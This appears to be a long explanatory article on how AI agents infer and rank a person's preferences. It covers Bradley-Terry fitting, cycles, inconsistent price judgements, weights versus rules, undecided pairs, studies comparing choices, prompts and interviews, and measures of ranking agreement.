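Suppose book A has a utility of 1.3 and book B has a utility of 0.5. The gap is 0.8, so the probability that A beats B is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.8)), or about 69%. Equal utilities give 50%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to both utilities doesn't change the probability. If a third book, C, is another 0.8 below B, the gap between A and C is 1.6, and A beats C with a probability of about 83%.

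In practice, the agent starts with the judgements and has to work out the utilities from them. A computer searches for the utilities that make the observed wins and losses most likely, and sorting the books by utility gives the ranking.

The 69% can describe either a reader who wavers and would pick A about seven times in ten, or an agent's confidence about a reader who knows exactly which book she wants. One answer from the reader can resolve the second kind of uncertainty, but not the first.

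### When the judgements form a cycle

Suppose the model gives a 90% probability that the reader prefers book A to book B, 80% that she prefers B to C, and 60% that she prefers C to A. Each prediction may look reasonable by itself, but every ranking of the three books contradicts at least one prediction.

If the agent records only the winner of each pair, every book has one win and Bradley-Terry gives all three the same utility. The agent then has to break the tie by a rule that has nothing to do with the reader, such as alphabetical order. If it uses the probabilities instead, A has 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 expected wins, B has 0.9 and C has 0.8. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these numbers gives the order A, B, C:

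| Pair | The model's judgement | After fitting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A over B | 90% | 63% |
| B over C | 80% | 53% |
| A over C | 40% | 67% |

The fit reverses the judgement about A and C and weakens the other two.

*Who can we trust?* (2026) compared the two versions of Bradley-Terry on models' judgements of text summaries. Both usually did better than averaging the probabilities for each summary. Using the probabilities usually beat using only the winners when the judgements came from several models, but it didn't always do so when they came from one.

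An agent can check for cycles before it commits to a ranking. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) recommends the coefficient of consistency, which statisticians developed to test human judges. Ten books form 120 groups of three, at most 40 of which can be cycles at once. The coefficient is 1 minus the number of cycles divided by 40, so it is 1 if there are no cycles and averages 0.25 if the model picks the winner of each pair at random.

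A high coefficient doesn't show that the ranking suits the reader. A model that always picked the first book named would score a perfect 1 if the prompts named each pair in alphabetical order, and its ranking would be alphabetical.

A lack of cycles in a model's judgements also doesn't show that the model would produce the same ranking again. Pokharel and colleagues had three models decide which homeless households or emergency patients should get help first. Llama's judgements contained the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed least from one run to the next.

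### Giving each book a score or a price

Scoring each book separately takes only ten answers, and sorted scores can't contain a cycle. But the model has to apply the same scale in all ten answers. *ListK* describes such scores as often unreliable when a model has no special training for the task. Whole-number scores also produce ties. If a model scores five books 7 out of 10, it leaves ten pairs undecided.

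*RLPO* (2026) points out that scoring options in isolation also ignores how they overlap. Two very similar books may both score highly even though the reader wants only one, as with the second snowboard in Project Deal.

Prices are useful to an agent that trades because they measure how strongly a person prefers one option to another. However, they must be consistent with one another. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' prices are consistent in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave models a written description of someone's preferences and asked for the most the person would pay for an item, such as a flight. They also named two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

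If the model's answers reflect a single utility function measured in dollars, an offer is worth the item's utility minus its price. Suppose the model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $420 for flight A, which costs $300, and up to $550 for flight B, which costs $400. Flight A would leave her $120 better off and flight B $150, so when the model compares the two directly, it should answer that B could cost $30 more and still be as good as A. If it answers that B would have to be $20 cheaper to match A, an agent would book B based on the first two answers and A based on the third.

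The researchers also checked whether direct comparisons add up. The difference between flights A and B should equal the difference between A and a third flight plus the difference between that flight and B.

The researchers used three descriptions of preferences each for flights, apartments and hotels, which made nine groups of questions. Each model answered 300 questions 15 times, so that random variation would largely average out. For each group, the researchers found the utilities that best reproduced the average answers. They allowed any utility for any item, so a model couldn't fail because its preferences were complicated. Then they calculated how large the remaining misfit would be if random variation were its only cause.

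For five of the six models, the misfit was too large in all nine groups. For Qwen, it was too large in four.

| Model | Misfit, flights | Misfit, apartments | Misfit, hotels | Direct answer conflicts with the two prices | Preference reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83% | 2.1% |
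| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 65% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 88% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 42% | 2.1% |

The misfit is the typical size of the remaining error as a percentage of the average listed price. The last two columns cover 48 comparisons per model and count only differences too large to attribute to random variation. In the reversals, the two methods clearly favour opposite offers.

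The sums of direct comparisons conflicted with the single direct answer in 6% to 69% of cases, depending on the model, but these conflicts rarely reversed a preference. In a small extra test, every model's error was larger when the researchers divided a change into 8 or 16 steps instead of 2.

The hotel results look much worse than the others partly because each hotel group had 23 questions about only three rooms, while each flight group had 38 questions about 19 flights. The fitted utilities therefore had more freedom to absorb inconsistencies between flights. Qwen failed the fewest tests but had the largest misfit on hotels, probably because its answers varied more from one attempt to the next, which makes a real inconsistency harder to detect.

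A ranking depends only on which offer is preferred, and the reversals affected one to six of the 48 comparisons. The inconsistencies are therefore more serious for an agent that decides how much to pay than for one that only orders a list. Ford and colleagues collected no answers from people, so they can't show which of two conflicting answers is closer to what a person wants. People's estimates of what they would pay also change with the wording of the question.

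### Setting weights for features

An agent can also describe the reader's taste once and apply the description to any book. One way is to give each feature a weight and add up the results. For example, a historical novel might get 3 points, and every book might lose half a point per 100 pages. A 600-page historical novel then scores 0 and a 200-page book of essays scores −1. If books lose 0.8 points per 100 pages instead, the novel scores −1.8 and the essays rank higher at −1.6. Both sets of weights are consistent with a reader saying "I love historical novels" and "I don't like long books."

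*Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space* (Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff, 2026) combines preferential Bayesian optimization with weights from an interview. The optimization method starts with a prior estimate of what a person values and learns their utility function from choices between two options. After each choice, it updates the estimated utility of all the options, including ones the person hasn't seen, and uses these estimates to pick the next pair.

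The researchers applied this to flats in Madrid. They had a language model interview a simulated user and compared three ways of setting the initial weights for features such as price. In the direct version, the model chose the weights. In the probabilistic version, the model only ranked the features by importance, and the system drew random weights that tended to be larger for the more important features. The static version used the same manually set weights for everyone.

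In each version, the system used the weights to invent five choices between flats, as if the user had made them. The simulated user then made 25 real ones. The researchers compared the resulting rankings of 50 flats with the user's own:

| Initial weights | Pair agreement at the end |
| --- | --- |
| set directly by the language model | 48.8% |
| the same for everyone | 60.5% |
| random, guided by the model's ranking of features | 61.3% |

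Ranking the flats at random scored 49.2%, so the weights the model set directly were too misleading for 25 choices by the user to make up for them. Eichelbeck and colleagues suggest that these weights reflected too much confidence in a wrong description of the user. The static weights may have done well because they favoured low prices, which suited most of the four personas in the experiment.

The difference between the other two versions is well within the margin of error, and it's unclear how much the interview contributed to either. The published formula centres every random weight on zero, so a feature's importance affects the size of its weight, but a high price is as likely to count in a flat's favour as against it. Both versions may have relied mostly on the user's 25 choices.

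A model can also revise its weights after seeing which option they rank first. *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (Jovine, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called LISTEN-U, in which the model reads a person's written priorities and sets a weight for each numerical feature. A program scores every option and shows the model a full description of the winner. The model looks for faults, such as a price that is too high for the brand, adjusts the weights and repeats the process. A second method, LISTEN-T, doesn't use weights. The model picks the best option from each of several random batches and then the best of those winners.

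The researchers tested LISTEN-T and LISTEN-U on flights, headphones and university exam timetables. For each task, someone with experience of it wrote down their priorities and ranked between 12 and 100 of the options. LISTEN-T consistently chose better options than random selection or averaging the features did. LISTEN-U did best on the exam timetables, where it had to choose from almost 5,000 timetables, but did poorly on a student's flight from Chicago to New York.

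Weights represent strict limits poorly. When the researchers gave the headphones request a firm budget and some required features, LISTEN-U's choices got much worse, while LISTEN-T's stayed about as good. A weight on price makes every extra dollar count equally, but a budget has no effect until the price exceeds it. "I give up on anything over 500 pages" is the same kind of limit.

Both methods look for one best option, and the main experiments scored only that option. LISTEN-U's weights also imply a ranking of the other options, but a good top option doesn't show that the rest of the ranking is right.

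### Writing rules instead

Rules can express limits and exceptions that weights can't. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, a system that writes such rules from a conversation. CLIPR looks at example tasks with several acceptable choices, works out which preferences would decide between the choices, and asks the user about those preferences. It then writes a short list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold." If its accuracy drops unexpectedly, it can ask another question and revise the rules, but it keeps a revision only if accuracy on earlier decisions doesn't fall.

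In a study with 30 participants aged 18 to 30, CLIPR and two other systems made choices in ambiguous situations, mostly in a kitchen. One of those two used the interview transcript directly, as Li and colleagues' method does, and the other learned from users' corrections.

| System | Situations like the examples | Unfamiliar situations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLIPR | 84.0% | 87.3% |
| Transcript used directly | 69.5% | 85.3% |
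| Learning from corrections | 61.4% | 80.5% |

CLIPR's lead over the transcript was statistically significant only in situations like the examples. The rules may not explain all of that lead, because CLIPR could also ask for clarification when its accuracy fell.

Turning a conversation into rules can lose details. In one exchange from the study, a user asked to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, and CLIPR wrote a rule against caffeinated drinks after lunch. Separate rules about genre and length also don't determine where a long historical novel should rank.

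The advantage of rules is that people can read and correct them. Almost all participants (96.7%) agreed that CLIPR's rules represented their preferences accurately. But *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) found, in experiments with about 900 people, that people can approve of a description that doesn't help predict their choices.

Researchers had a language model name ten features that matter when people choose films, such as emotional depth and humour, and another ten for moral dilemmas. Each participant made 20 choices, and the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to these choices. The model predicted choices better with the named features than with ten random combinations of features, by 6.8 percentage points for films and 8.1 for dilemmas.

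Some participants also saw what the system had inferred from each choice and could approve or remove each inference. Their corrections improved predictions by another 4.5 points for dilemmas but not for films. The participants who chose films still preferred descriptions of their taste that included their corrections.

### Pairs that the conversation leaves open

Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would assume she wanted small classes, but her choice fits equally well with a preference for universities whose names come early in the alphabet. This is called underdetermination, meaning the evidence fits more than one conclusion.

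Conversations also fit more than one ranking. On the earlier list of five crime novels and five other books, learning only that the reader prefers every crime novel to all five of the others settles 25 of the 45 pairs. Each group of five can be ordered in 120 ways, so 14,400 rankings fit what she said. Two of these rankings can disagree on all 20 open pairs, for a pair agreement of only 56%. An agent that has to return a full ranking must pick one of the 14,400, and the reader can't tell which parts of it are guesses.

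In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested whether GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS 120B recognize such gaps. All four did far better on questions that had an answer than on questions that didn't.

In one task, the models received someone's incomplete ranking and were asked to order four items, two of which weren't in it. The correct response was to order only the two listed items. Three models never did this, and Gemini did so at most 20% of the time, even though the prompt included the words "if known". Some models filled the gaps with assumptions such as alphabetical order.

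In another task, the models received a person's ranking of single items and had to say which of two bundles the person would prefer. For example, if someone likes pizza most and sushi second, would they rather have sushi and tiramisu or burgers and jambalaya? When neither bundle was better item by item, the models almost always chose the one with the person's favourite item, even when the favourite was the only item in its bundle and the other bundle had 20. When the models could write and run code, they built the same assumption into their programs.

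Hosseini and colleagues also gave the models up to 150 statements of the form "this person prefers X to Y", covering 100 items, and asked about pairs that the statements didn't mention directly. Some pairs had an answer, which a model could find by following a chain of statements. Others had none. This is how often each model was right, with and without the option "not enough information to decide", when there were 150 statements and the chains were long:

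| Model | No answer exists, open question | No answer exists, with the option | An answer exists, open question | An answer exists, with the option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS seem very good at identifying undecided pairs, but they often answered "undecided" when an answer existed. Frequent "undecided" answers are useful only if they are given for the right pairs. Offering "undecided" as an option made every model recognize the undecided pairs, but it also made Claude miss two-thirds of the answers it had previously found.

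On questions without an answer, Claude usually favoured the item that beat more of the others. This is much like Copeland's method, and is a sensible guess if someone needs a full ranking. Guessing also doesn't lower an agent's average score if the experimenter scores every pair. Guessing is a problem when the agent acts on a guess as if the person had stated it.

### Rankings that show their uncertainty

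An agent can report a probability for each pair instead of only an order. "A over B, 69%" and "A over B, 97%" lead to the same ranking, but the second justifies more risk in a trade.

A model can also return a partial ranking that orders only the pairs it can predict with reasonable confidence. In *Label Ranking with Abstention*, Cheng and Hüllermeier (2011) predict a probability for every possible ranking, use these to calculate how likely each option in a pair is to come first, and leave the pair undecided if neither probability meets a set threshold.

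The threshold has to apply to probabilities that are consistent with each other. In the earlier cycle, the model's own judgements were 90% for A over B, 80% for B over C and 60% for C over A. A threshold of 70% keeps the first two and leaves A and C undecided, although the first two imply that A comes before C. A threshold of 55% keeps the whole cycle. After the Bradley-Terry fit, a threshold of 60% puts A above both B and C and leaves B and C undecided, which is a valid partial ranking. Bradley-Terry probabilities always give a valid partial ranking, because if A is well ahead of B and B is well ahead of C, A must be even further ahead of C.

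*A Margin-based MLE for Crowdsourced Partial Ranking* (2018) instead sets a threshold on the difference between two options' utilities, and estimates it from comparisons in which people could decline to choose. If the difference is smaller than this margin, the pair stays undecided. In the Bradley-Terry model, a margin of 0.8 is the same as a 69% threshold on the probability that one option is preferred to the other.

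A higher threshold makes the remaining predictions more reliable but leaves more pairs undecided. *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank* (2025) handles this trade-off by minimizing errors while deciding at least a set share of the pairs. Suppose an agent is right about 80% of the time on 15 of the 45 pairs and guesses on the other 30. Its full ranking gets 12 + 15 = 27 pairs right on average, about as many as the agents in Project Swap. If it can tell which 15 pairs those are, it can act on them with 80% accuracy and ask the reader about another pair when it matters.

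Asking the model for the ranking several times can reveal some of those pairs, since an order that changes from run to run is uncertain. But an order that stays the same may still be a guess. Hosseini and colleagues reran 60 of the undecidable bundle questions on Claude and GPT-OSS, both with the usual randomness in their answers and with the randomness at a minimum. None of the answers from either model acknowledged that the question had no answer.

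## How accuracy changes with choices, written descriptions and long interviews

An agent that has only a five-minute chat to go on might infer a person's preferences more accurately with a different kind of evidence, such as the person's past choices, or with much more of the same kind, such as a two-hour interview. Researchers have tested both on real people. The extra evidence helped a lot in some studies and hardly at all in others, and much of the difference seems to come from how closely the evidence resembled what the agent had to predict.

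### Thirteen choices against a written prompt

Ellis and Huang made the most direct comparison. Each of their 267 American participants chose between two lotteries 13 times. With these choices on the screen, they then had at least a minute to write a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose lotteries for them. Finally, they made 13 new choices between two lotteries, and the agents had to predict these choices rather than a ranking. Participants had a reason to take the prompt seriously because an agent's picks could determine their bonus.

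Claude Opus 4.5 made the predictions, from different evidence each time:

| What the agent knew about the person | New choices predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| nothing | 65% |
| two choices from easy questions | 68% |
| the person's written prompt | 71% |
| a prompt Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| all 13 choices | 74% |

Random guessing would score 50%. A standard economic model fitted to the same 13 choices scored 75%, so Claude used the choices about as well as a purpose-built method does.

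The differences are small in absolute terms. The agent got about 1.2 more of the 13 questions right with the 13 choices than with no information, and about 0.8 more with the prompt. Two of the 13 questions were easy enough that both agents almost always got them right. On the other 11, the agent with the choices was right about 70% of the time and the agent with the prompt about 66%.

With as few as two choices, the agent could match the prompt, as long as the choices came from the harder questions. In an easy question, one lottery is plainly better, so nearly everyone answers the same way and the answer reveals little about the person.

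The choices had an advantage over the prompt because many of the new questions were close variants of the old ones, some with ten times as much money at stake. A written description should be more useful when the new options look different from the old ones, but this experiment didn't test that.

Most people also wrote less informative prompts than they could have. People's prompts averaged 239 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,546 and were almost as useful as the choices themselves, so text can convey the information. Some models also have trouble writing such prompts. When GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts and made the predictions, it scored 71%, no better than with the prompts people had written.

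### Allais-type choices

Six of the 13 questions in each round tested for patterns named after the economist Maurice Allais, who described them in 1953. Suppose someone can choose between $30 for certain and an 80% chance of $40, and takes the $30. The experimenter then divides both probabilities by four, so the options are a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $40. Many people now choose the chance of $40.

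This switch is inconsistent with expected utility theory, in which a lottery's value is the sum of each prize's utility times its probability. If the utility of $30 is greater than 0.8 times the utility of $40, dividing both by four doesn't change which is greater. Economists call the switch the common ratio effect. In the related common consequence effect, both lotteries include the same chance of the same prize, and people change their choice when the experimenter replaces that shared prize with nothing.

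Ellis and Huang counted how many times each participant switched, in either direction, out of four opportunities. A quarter of participants never switched, and 23% switched three or four times. The two agents were about equally accurate for people who never switched. Each additional switch was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 percentage points for the agent with the prompt and 2.6 points for the agent with the choices. For someone who switched all four times, these estimates imply an accuracy of about 61% for the agent with the prompt and 68% for the agent with the choices.

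Ellis and Huang suggest that people who don't follow expected utility theory have more to explain. Someone who follows the theory mostly needs to describe how much risk she accepts. Someone who pays extra for certainty but gambles when nothing is certain has to describe both habits, and she may never have noticed the second, even though her choices show both.

Some of the switches could be careless answers. A person who tossed a coin for every question would switch half the time. Carelessness would make someone harder to predict from any evidence, but it doesn't obviously explain why accuracy fell more with the prompts than with the choices.

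### Choosing the wrong agent

Participants also decided whether an agent should act on their choices or on their prompt. The choices gave better predictions for 46% of participants and the prompt for 28%, with a tie for the rest. Among participants without a tie, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which is not significantly different from chance.

Most did pick the agent they expected to do better, or at least equally well, but their expectations were inaccurate. Those who chose the prompt believed on average that it was more accurate, but it was actually less accurate. Those who chose the agent with their past choices were right on average about which was better, but greatly overestimated the difference. With only 13 questions, luck also affects which agent does better for a particular person, so even someone with excellent judgment would sometimes have picked the less accurate one.

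When a person's description of themselves (the prompt) and their choices lead to different predictions, an agent given both must decide which to trust. The Claude agent given only the prompt and the one given only the choices disagreed about a quarter of the time. Given both, Claude followed the prompt in 67% of these conflicts, while GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of its own. One of the two predictions must be correct in each conflict, and the overall gap in accuracy implies that the prompt was right in only about 43% of Claude's conflicts, so Claude followed the prompt more often than the prompt was right.

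### Fifty tasks, described and ranked

Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, studied 781 workers on Prolific, a website where people do research tasks for pay. Each wrote a short description of the tasks they liked and disliked, as if a friend were going to pick tasks for them. They then gave a full ranking of 50 tasks, such as a 35-minute map exercise for $7.50. They could earn a bonus for descriptions that fitted their rankings.

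A language model turned each description into utilities, using the gamble method that goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern. For each task, the model estimated the probability at which the person would be indifferent between getting that task for certain and entering a lottery that gave them their favourite task with that probability and their least suitable task otherwise. That probability became the task's utility. The favourite came from the person's own ranking, so the method didn't rely entirely on text.

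The researchers sorted the tasks by utility to get an inferred ranking, then compared it with the stated one after removing the favourite from both. The inferred rankings were clearly closer to the stated ones than random orders were, but the researchers showed this only in a chart, without an average score. They also didn't compare the inferred rankings with a generic ranking, such as one that put short, well-paid tasks first.

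The stated rankings were an unreliable standard because most people sorted only part of the list. The 50 tasks first appeared in random order. Fully sorting them takes about 39 moves on average, but the submitted rankings were only about 19 moves from the starting order. People typically moved their favourites to the top and left much of the middle where it was.

Random ordering in a person's stated ranking limits how high an agent can score. Suppose someone carefully orders her ten favourite tasks and leaves the other 40 in random order. An agent that knew her preferences perfectly would match her ranking on all 445 pairs that include a top-ten task, but on average only half of the other 780, for a pair agreement of 68%.

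The model's rankings were closer to those of participants who made more moves, with a correlation of −0.38 between the number of moves and the number of reversed pairs. Incomplete sorting would produce this pattern, and so would people who rank more carefully also tending to write better descriptions.

Rusak and colleagues therefore ran a second test that asked for a simpler judgment. They simulated markets of 50 people in which each task could go to only one person, and assigned the tasks in three ways:

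| Procedure | Evidence it used | How it worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random serial dictatorship | people's ranked lists | in random order, each person got the highest task on their list that was still free |
| Hylland-Zeckhauser | utilities from the written descriptions | people used equal budgets of artificial money to buy chances of getting tasks |
| Application game | one task named by each person | if several people named the same task, one of them got it at random |

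Two days later, 704 of the participants returned and chose among the tasks that these procedures had assigned to them, without knowing which procedure had assigned each task. In markets where people's tastes differed, about 45% chose the task from the application game and about 35% chose the one from their ranked list, which leaves about 20% for the one from their written description. In crowded markets, where people wanted the same tasks, the share choosing the task from the description was substantially higher, but the task from the ranked list was the most popular choice.

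Written descriptions did better than ranked lists only in the simulations of crowded markets, where the procedure based on descriptions gave more people a task near the top of their preferences than random serial dictatorship did. This doesn't show that the descriptions captured people's order of preference better than their own lists, because the two procedures also differed in whether they used strength of preference, which matters most when several people want the same task.

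### Reviews of particular items

Recommendation researchers have compared text with ratings for longer. The usual method, collaborative filtering, uses the ratings of people with similar histories to predict how someone will rate an item. It works poorly for new users, who have rated little or nothing. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (2023) studied whether a written description of someone's tastes could make up for the missing ratings.

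Cruz, Kleinberg and Abebe (2026), in *Text as the Richest Preference Signal*, found that text did much better than collaborative filtering for users with short histories and remained competitive as the histories grew. Combining text with ratings worked best. When a language model reduced the text to a small table of features, the table kept most of the text's predictive value, which suggests that the useful part of a long description may be quite short.

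Accuracy also depends on what the text is about. *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs* (2025) found that people's reviews of particular items led to better predictions of how they would rate other items than general descriptions of their preferences did. On one dataset, adding reviews raised the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual ratings by 0.147 for OpenAI's o3 model. This correlation measures how similar two orders are, on a scale from −1 to 1, so the result is closer to a test of rankings than most of the other results.

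If the same holds in conversation, an agent with five minutes should spend some of that time asking what the reader thought of particular novels. A comment like "I gave up on it when the narrator changed" describes one book but may help the agent judge how much the reader would like several others. However, answers in a chat are likely to be shorter and less considered than written reviews.

### A two-hour interview

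*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used far more information about each person. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, on subjects from their life stories to their views on social issues. The transcripts averaged 6,491 words.

Participants also took the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey on subjects such as politics, religion and family. The researchers removed questions that overlapped substantially with the interview. The study first appeared in 2024, and its current version uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict each person's answers to 150 core questions. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the person's answer exactly.

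| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched |
| --- | --- |
| random guessing | 35% |
| the most common answer among participants | 59.3% |
| a short self-description | 59.7% |
| demographic facts, such as age and political party | 60.4% |
| a random fifth of the interview | 67.1% |
| the full interview | 69.4% |
| answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| the interview and the survey answers | 72.8% |
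| the person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

A short self-description barely improved accuracy here, although a prompt of a few sentences had raised it by six points in the lottery experiment. The likely reason is that the prompts were about choosing lotteries, while the self-descriptions covered background and personality and were used to predict answers on all kinds of subjects.

A fifth of the interview gave about three-quarters of the full interview's gain over demographic facts. The researchers removed random parts of the transcript, so what remained could still touch on subjects from the whole two hours, and a 24-minute interview might not do as well.

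Part of the gain came from answers that participants had stated or implied in their interviews. Park and colleagues estimate that participants stated the answer to about one in ten survey questions and gave a basis for inferring it for about another four in ten. For example, a participant who says they are a full-time student probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

The interviews didn't improve predictions in five economic games, in which participants made choices that affected how much money they and other people received. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions from demographic facts were off by 0.27 on average, and predictions from the interview and survey answers by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21, so there was room to improve. The two-hour interviews about people's lives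 apparently contained little that Claude could use to predict how they would divide money. In the lottery experiment, by contrast, just two well-chosen decisions about money clearly improved the predictions.

### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

Researchers and companies often call such a simulation of a real person a digital twin. Gupta reported in Science News that digital twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they are modelled on (*AI agents aren’t ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, September 2026). The study Gupta described is almost certainly *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in *Science Advances*, according to InternetUA's *Цифрові двійники ШІ* (2026).

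Peng and colleagues built their twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, which took about 145 minutes to answer. They then ran 19 new studies in which 1,784 of these people and their twins answered the same questions, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. GPT-4.1 generated the twins' answers. The studies measured 164 outcomes in all, mostly survey answers.

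The researchers scored how close each answer was, so a twin that answered 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when its person answered 5 got 83% for that question. They also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers:

| What GPT-4.1 knew about the person | Average closeness | Average correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing, with answers drawn at random instead | 62.9% | 0.00 |
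| nothing | 73.4% | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.15 |
| answers to more than 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.20 |

The hundreds of extra answers improved the correlation between the twins' predictions and people's actual answers, but didn't bring the predictions significantly closer to those answers than 14 demographic facts did. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over their lives as 2 and 4. A model given only the demographics predicts 3 for both, while the full twins predict 3 and 5. Each prediction is still one point off, but the twins' predictions show which person feels less in control.

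An agent that ranks books for a reader has to know which of two novels that reader prefers. Knowing that one reader likes a novel more than another reader does can help a seller find a buyer, but it isn't enough to rank books for either reader.

The twins' answers were also too alike, varying less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers GPT-4.1 gave without any personal information than to those of the people the twins represented. A summary about a tenth as long as the full set of answers worked about as well. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't do better overall.

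Park and colleagues repeated the comparison on their own data, measuring how often simulations matched the person and how often they matched the generic model. With only demographic facts, Claude's simulations matched the generic model's answers 75% of the time and the person's 61% of the time. With the interview and survey answers, they matched the generic model 64% of the time and the person 73%. So a simulation can move away from the generic answer, at least on subjects that its evidence covers well. The improvement over Peng and colleagues' results could also come from using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, or from differences in the questions the two studies asked.

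A smaller study, HugAgent, separated people's existing views from their reactions to new situations. According to Huxiu's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), researchers at MIT and elsewhere interviewed 54 people about subjects such as universal healthcare, public surveillance and denser housing. The best accuracy was 77.6% for people's current views but 68.6% for their answers about new hypothetical situations. Participants matched their own earlier answers 85.7% of the time after two weeks.

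The interview raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the new situations from 39.8% to 63.1%. Longer interviews didn't reliably improve accuracy further, and Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell from 61.8% to 59.0% as the number of rounds increased.

Predicting whether someone would change their mind was the hardest part. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right only 49% of the time, but when it predicted a change, it got the direction right 89% of the time.

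### Why the percentages don't fit on one scale

Lining up these results would suggest that 13 lottery choices (74%) tell an agent more about a person than a two-hour interview (69%), and that both tell it more than a five-minute chat about books (61%). But random guessing scores 50% on pairs of lotteries or books, 35% on the General Social Survey and 63% on Peng and colleagues' measure of closeness. Predictions that ignore the individual also do much better on some tests than on others:

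| Study | What counts as accurate | Without personal information | With personal information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ellis and Huang | the same choice between two lotteries | 65% | 74% |
| Park and colleagues | exactly the same survey answer | 59% | 73% |
| Peng and colleagues | a nearby answer, with partial credit | 73% | 75% |
| HugAgent, using GPT-4o | the same answer about a new situation | 40% | 63% |

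The gains in the last two columns are more informative than the scores, but neither can be compared across studies. HugAgent's 23-point gain is large partly because GPT-4o did poorly without the interview. In Park and colleagues' study, the first figure comes from giving everyone the most common answer, which requires knowing how other participants answered.

The same predictions can even look good on one measure and terrible on another. Suppose a reader would rate three books 7, 6 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and two agents predict her ratings:

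| | Book A | Book B | Book C | Exact matches | Closeness | Pair agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reader's ratings | 7 | 6 | 5 | | | |
| First agent | 5 | 6 | 7 | 33% | 78% | 0% |
| Second agent | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0% | 50% | 100% |

The first agent does better on both measures used for survey answers, but it would trade away her favourite book. The second agent badly underestimates how much she likes all three books, but it would always choose correctly between them. A survey score can't be converted into pair agreement because it doesn't show whether the errors change the order.

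Some studies also divide a model's accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers. Peng and colleagues report that the 2024 version of Park and colleagues' study reached 85% this way. By the same calculation, giving everyone the most common answer in the current version of the study would score 75%, so 85% is less impressive than it sounds.

The lottery experiment looks most like the book ranking in Project Swap, since both come down to choices between two options, with chance at 50%. An agent that knew nothing about a person predicted 65% of their lottery choices, while agents in Project Swap got 61% of pairs right after talking to people about books. Some lotteries were plainly better than their alternatives, so the agent could often predict what a stranger would choose, but few pairs of novels are that easy to predict.

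## Scoring the agreement between two rankings

Pair agreement is one of several ways to compare an inferred ranking with a stated one. Other measures penalize the same mistakes differently, and on some of them random guessing doesn't average 50%.

### Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho

Kendall's tau is based on pairs. With n options and no ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (n(n − 1)/2)

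Tau equals twice the pair agreement minus 1. Suppose a reader ranks five books A B C D E and her agent predicts B A C E D. The agent reverses two of the ten pairs, A and B, and D and E, and orders the other eight correctly. Its pair agreement is 80% and its tau is (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6.

Spearman's rho is based on positions. If d is the number of places between an option's positions in the two rankings,

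ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

In the example, A, B, D and E are each one place off and C is in the right place, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A higher rho than tau doesn't mean the agent did better on rho, because the two scales aren't comparable except at −1, 0 and 1.

Because rho squares the distances, one large error lowers it more than several small ones. The prediction A B D E C also reverses two pairs, but it puts C two places too low and D and E one place too high. Σd² is now 6 and rho falls to 0.7, while tau stays at 0.6. When an agent has to choose between two options, tau is easier to interpret because it converts directly into the share of such choices the agent would get right.

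### Giving the top of the list more weight

Of the 120 possible orders of five books, nine have 80% pair agreement with the reader's. Five of these put her favourite first, three put her second choice first, and one puts her third choice first. All nine get the same score, but the difference matters a great deal if the agent will bring home only one book.

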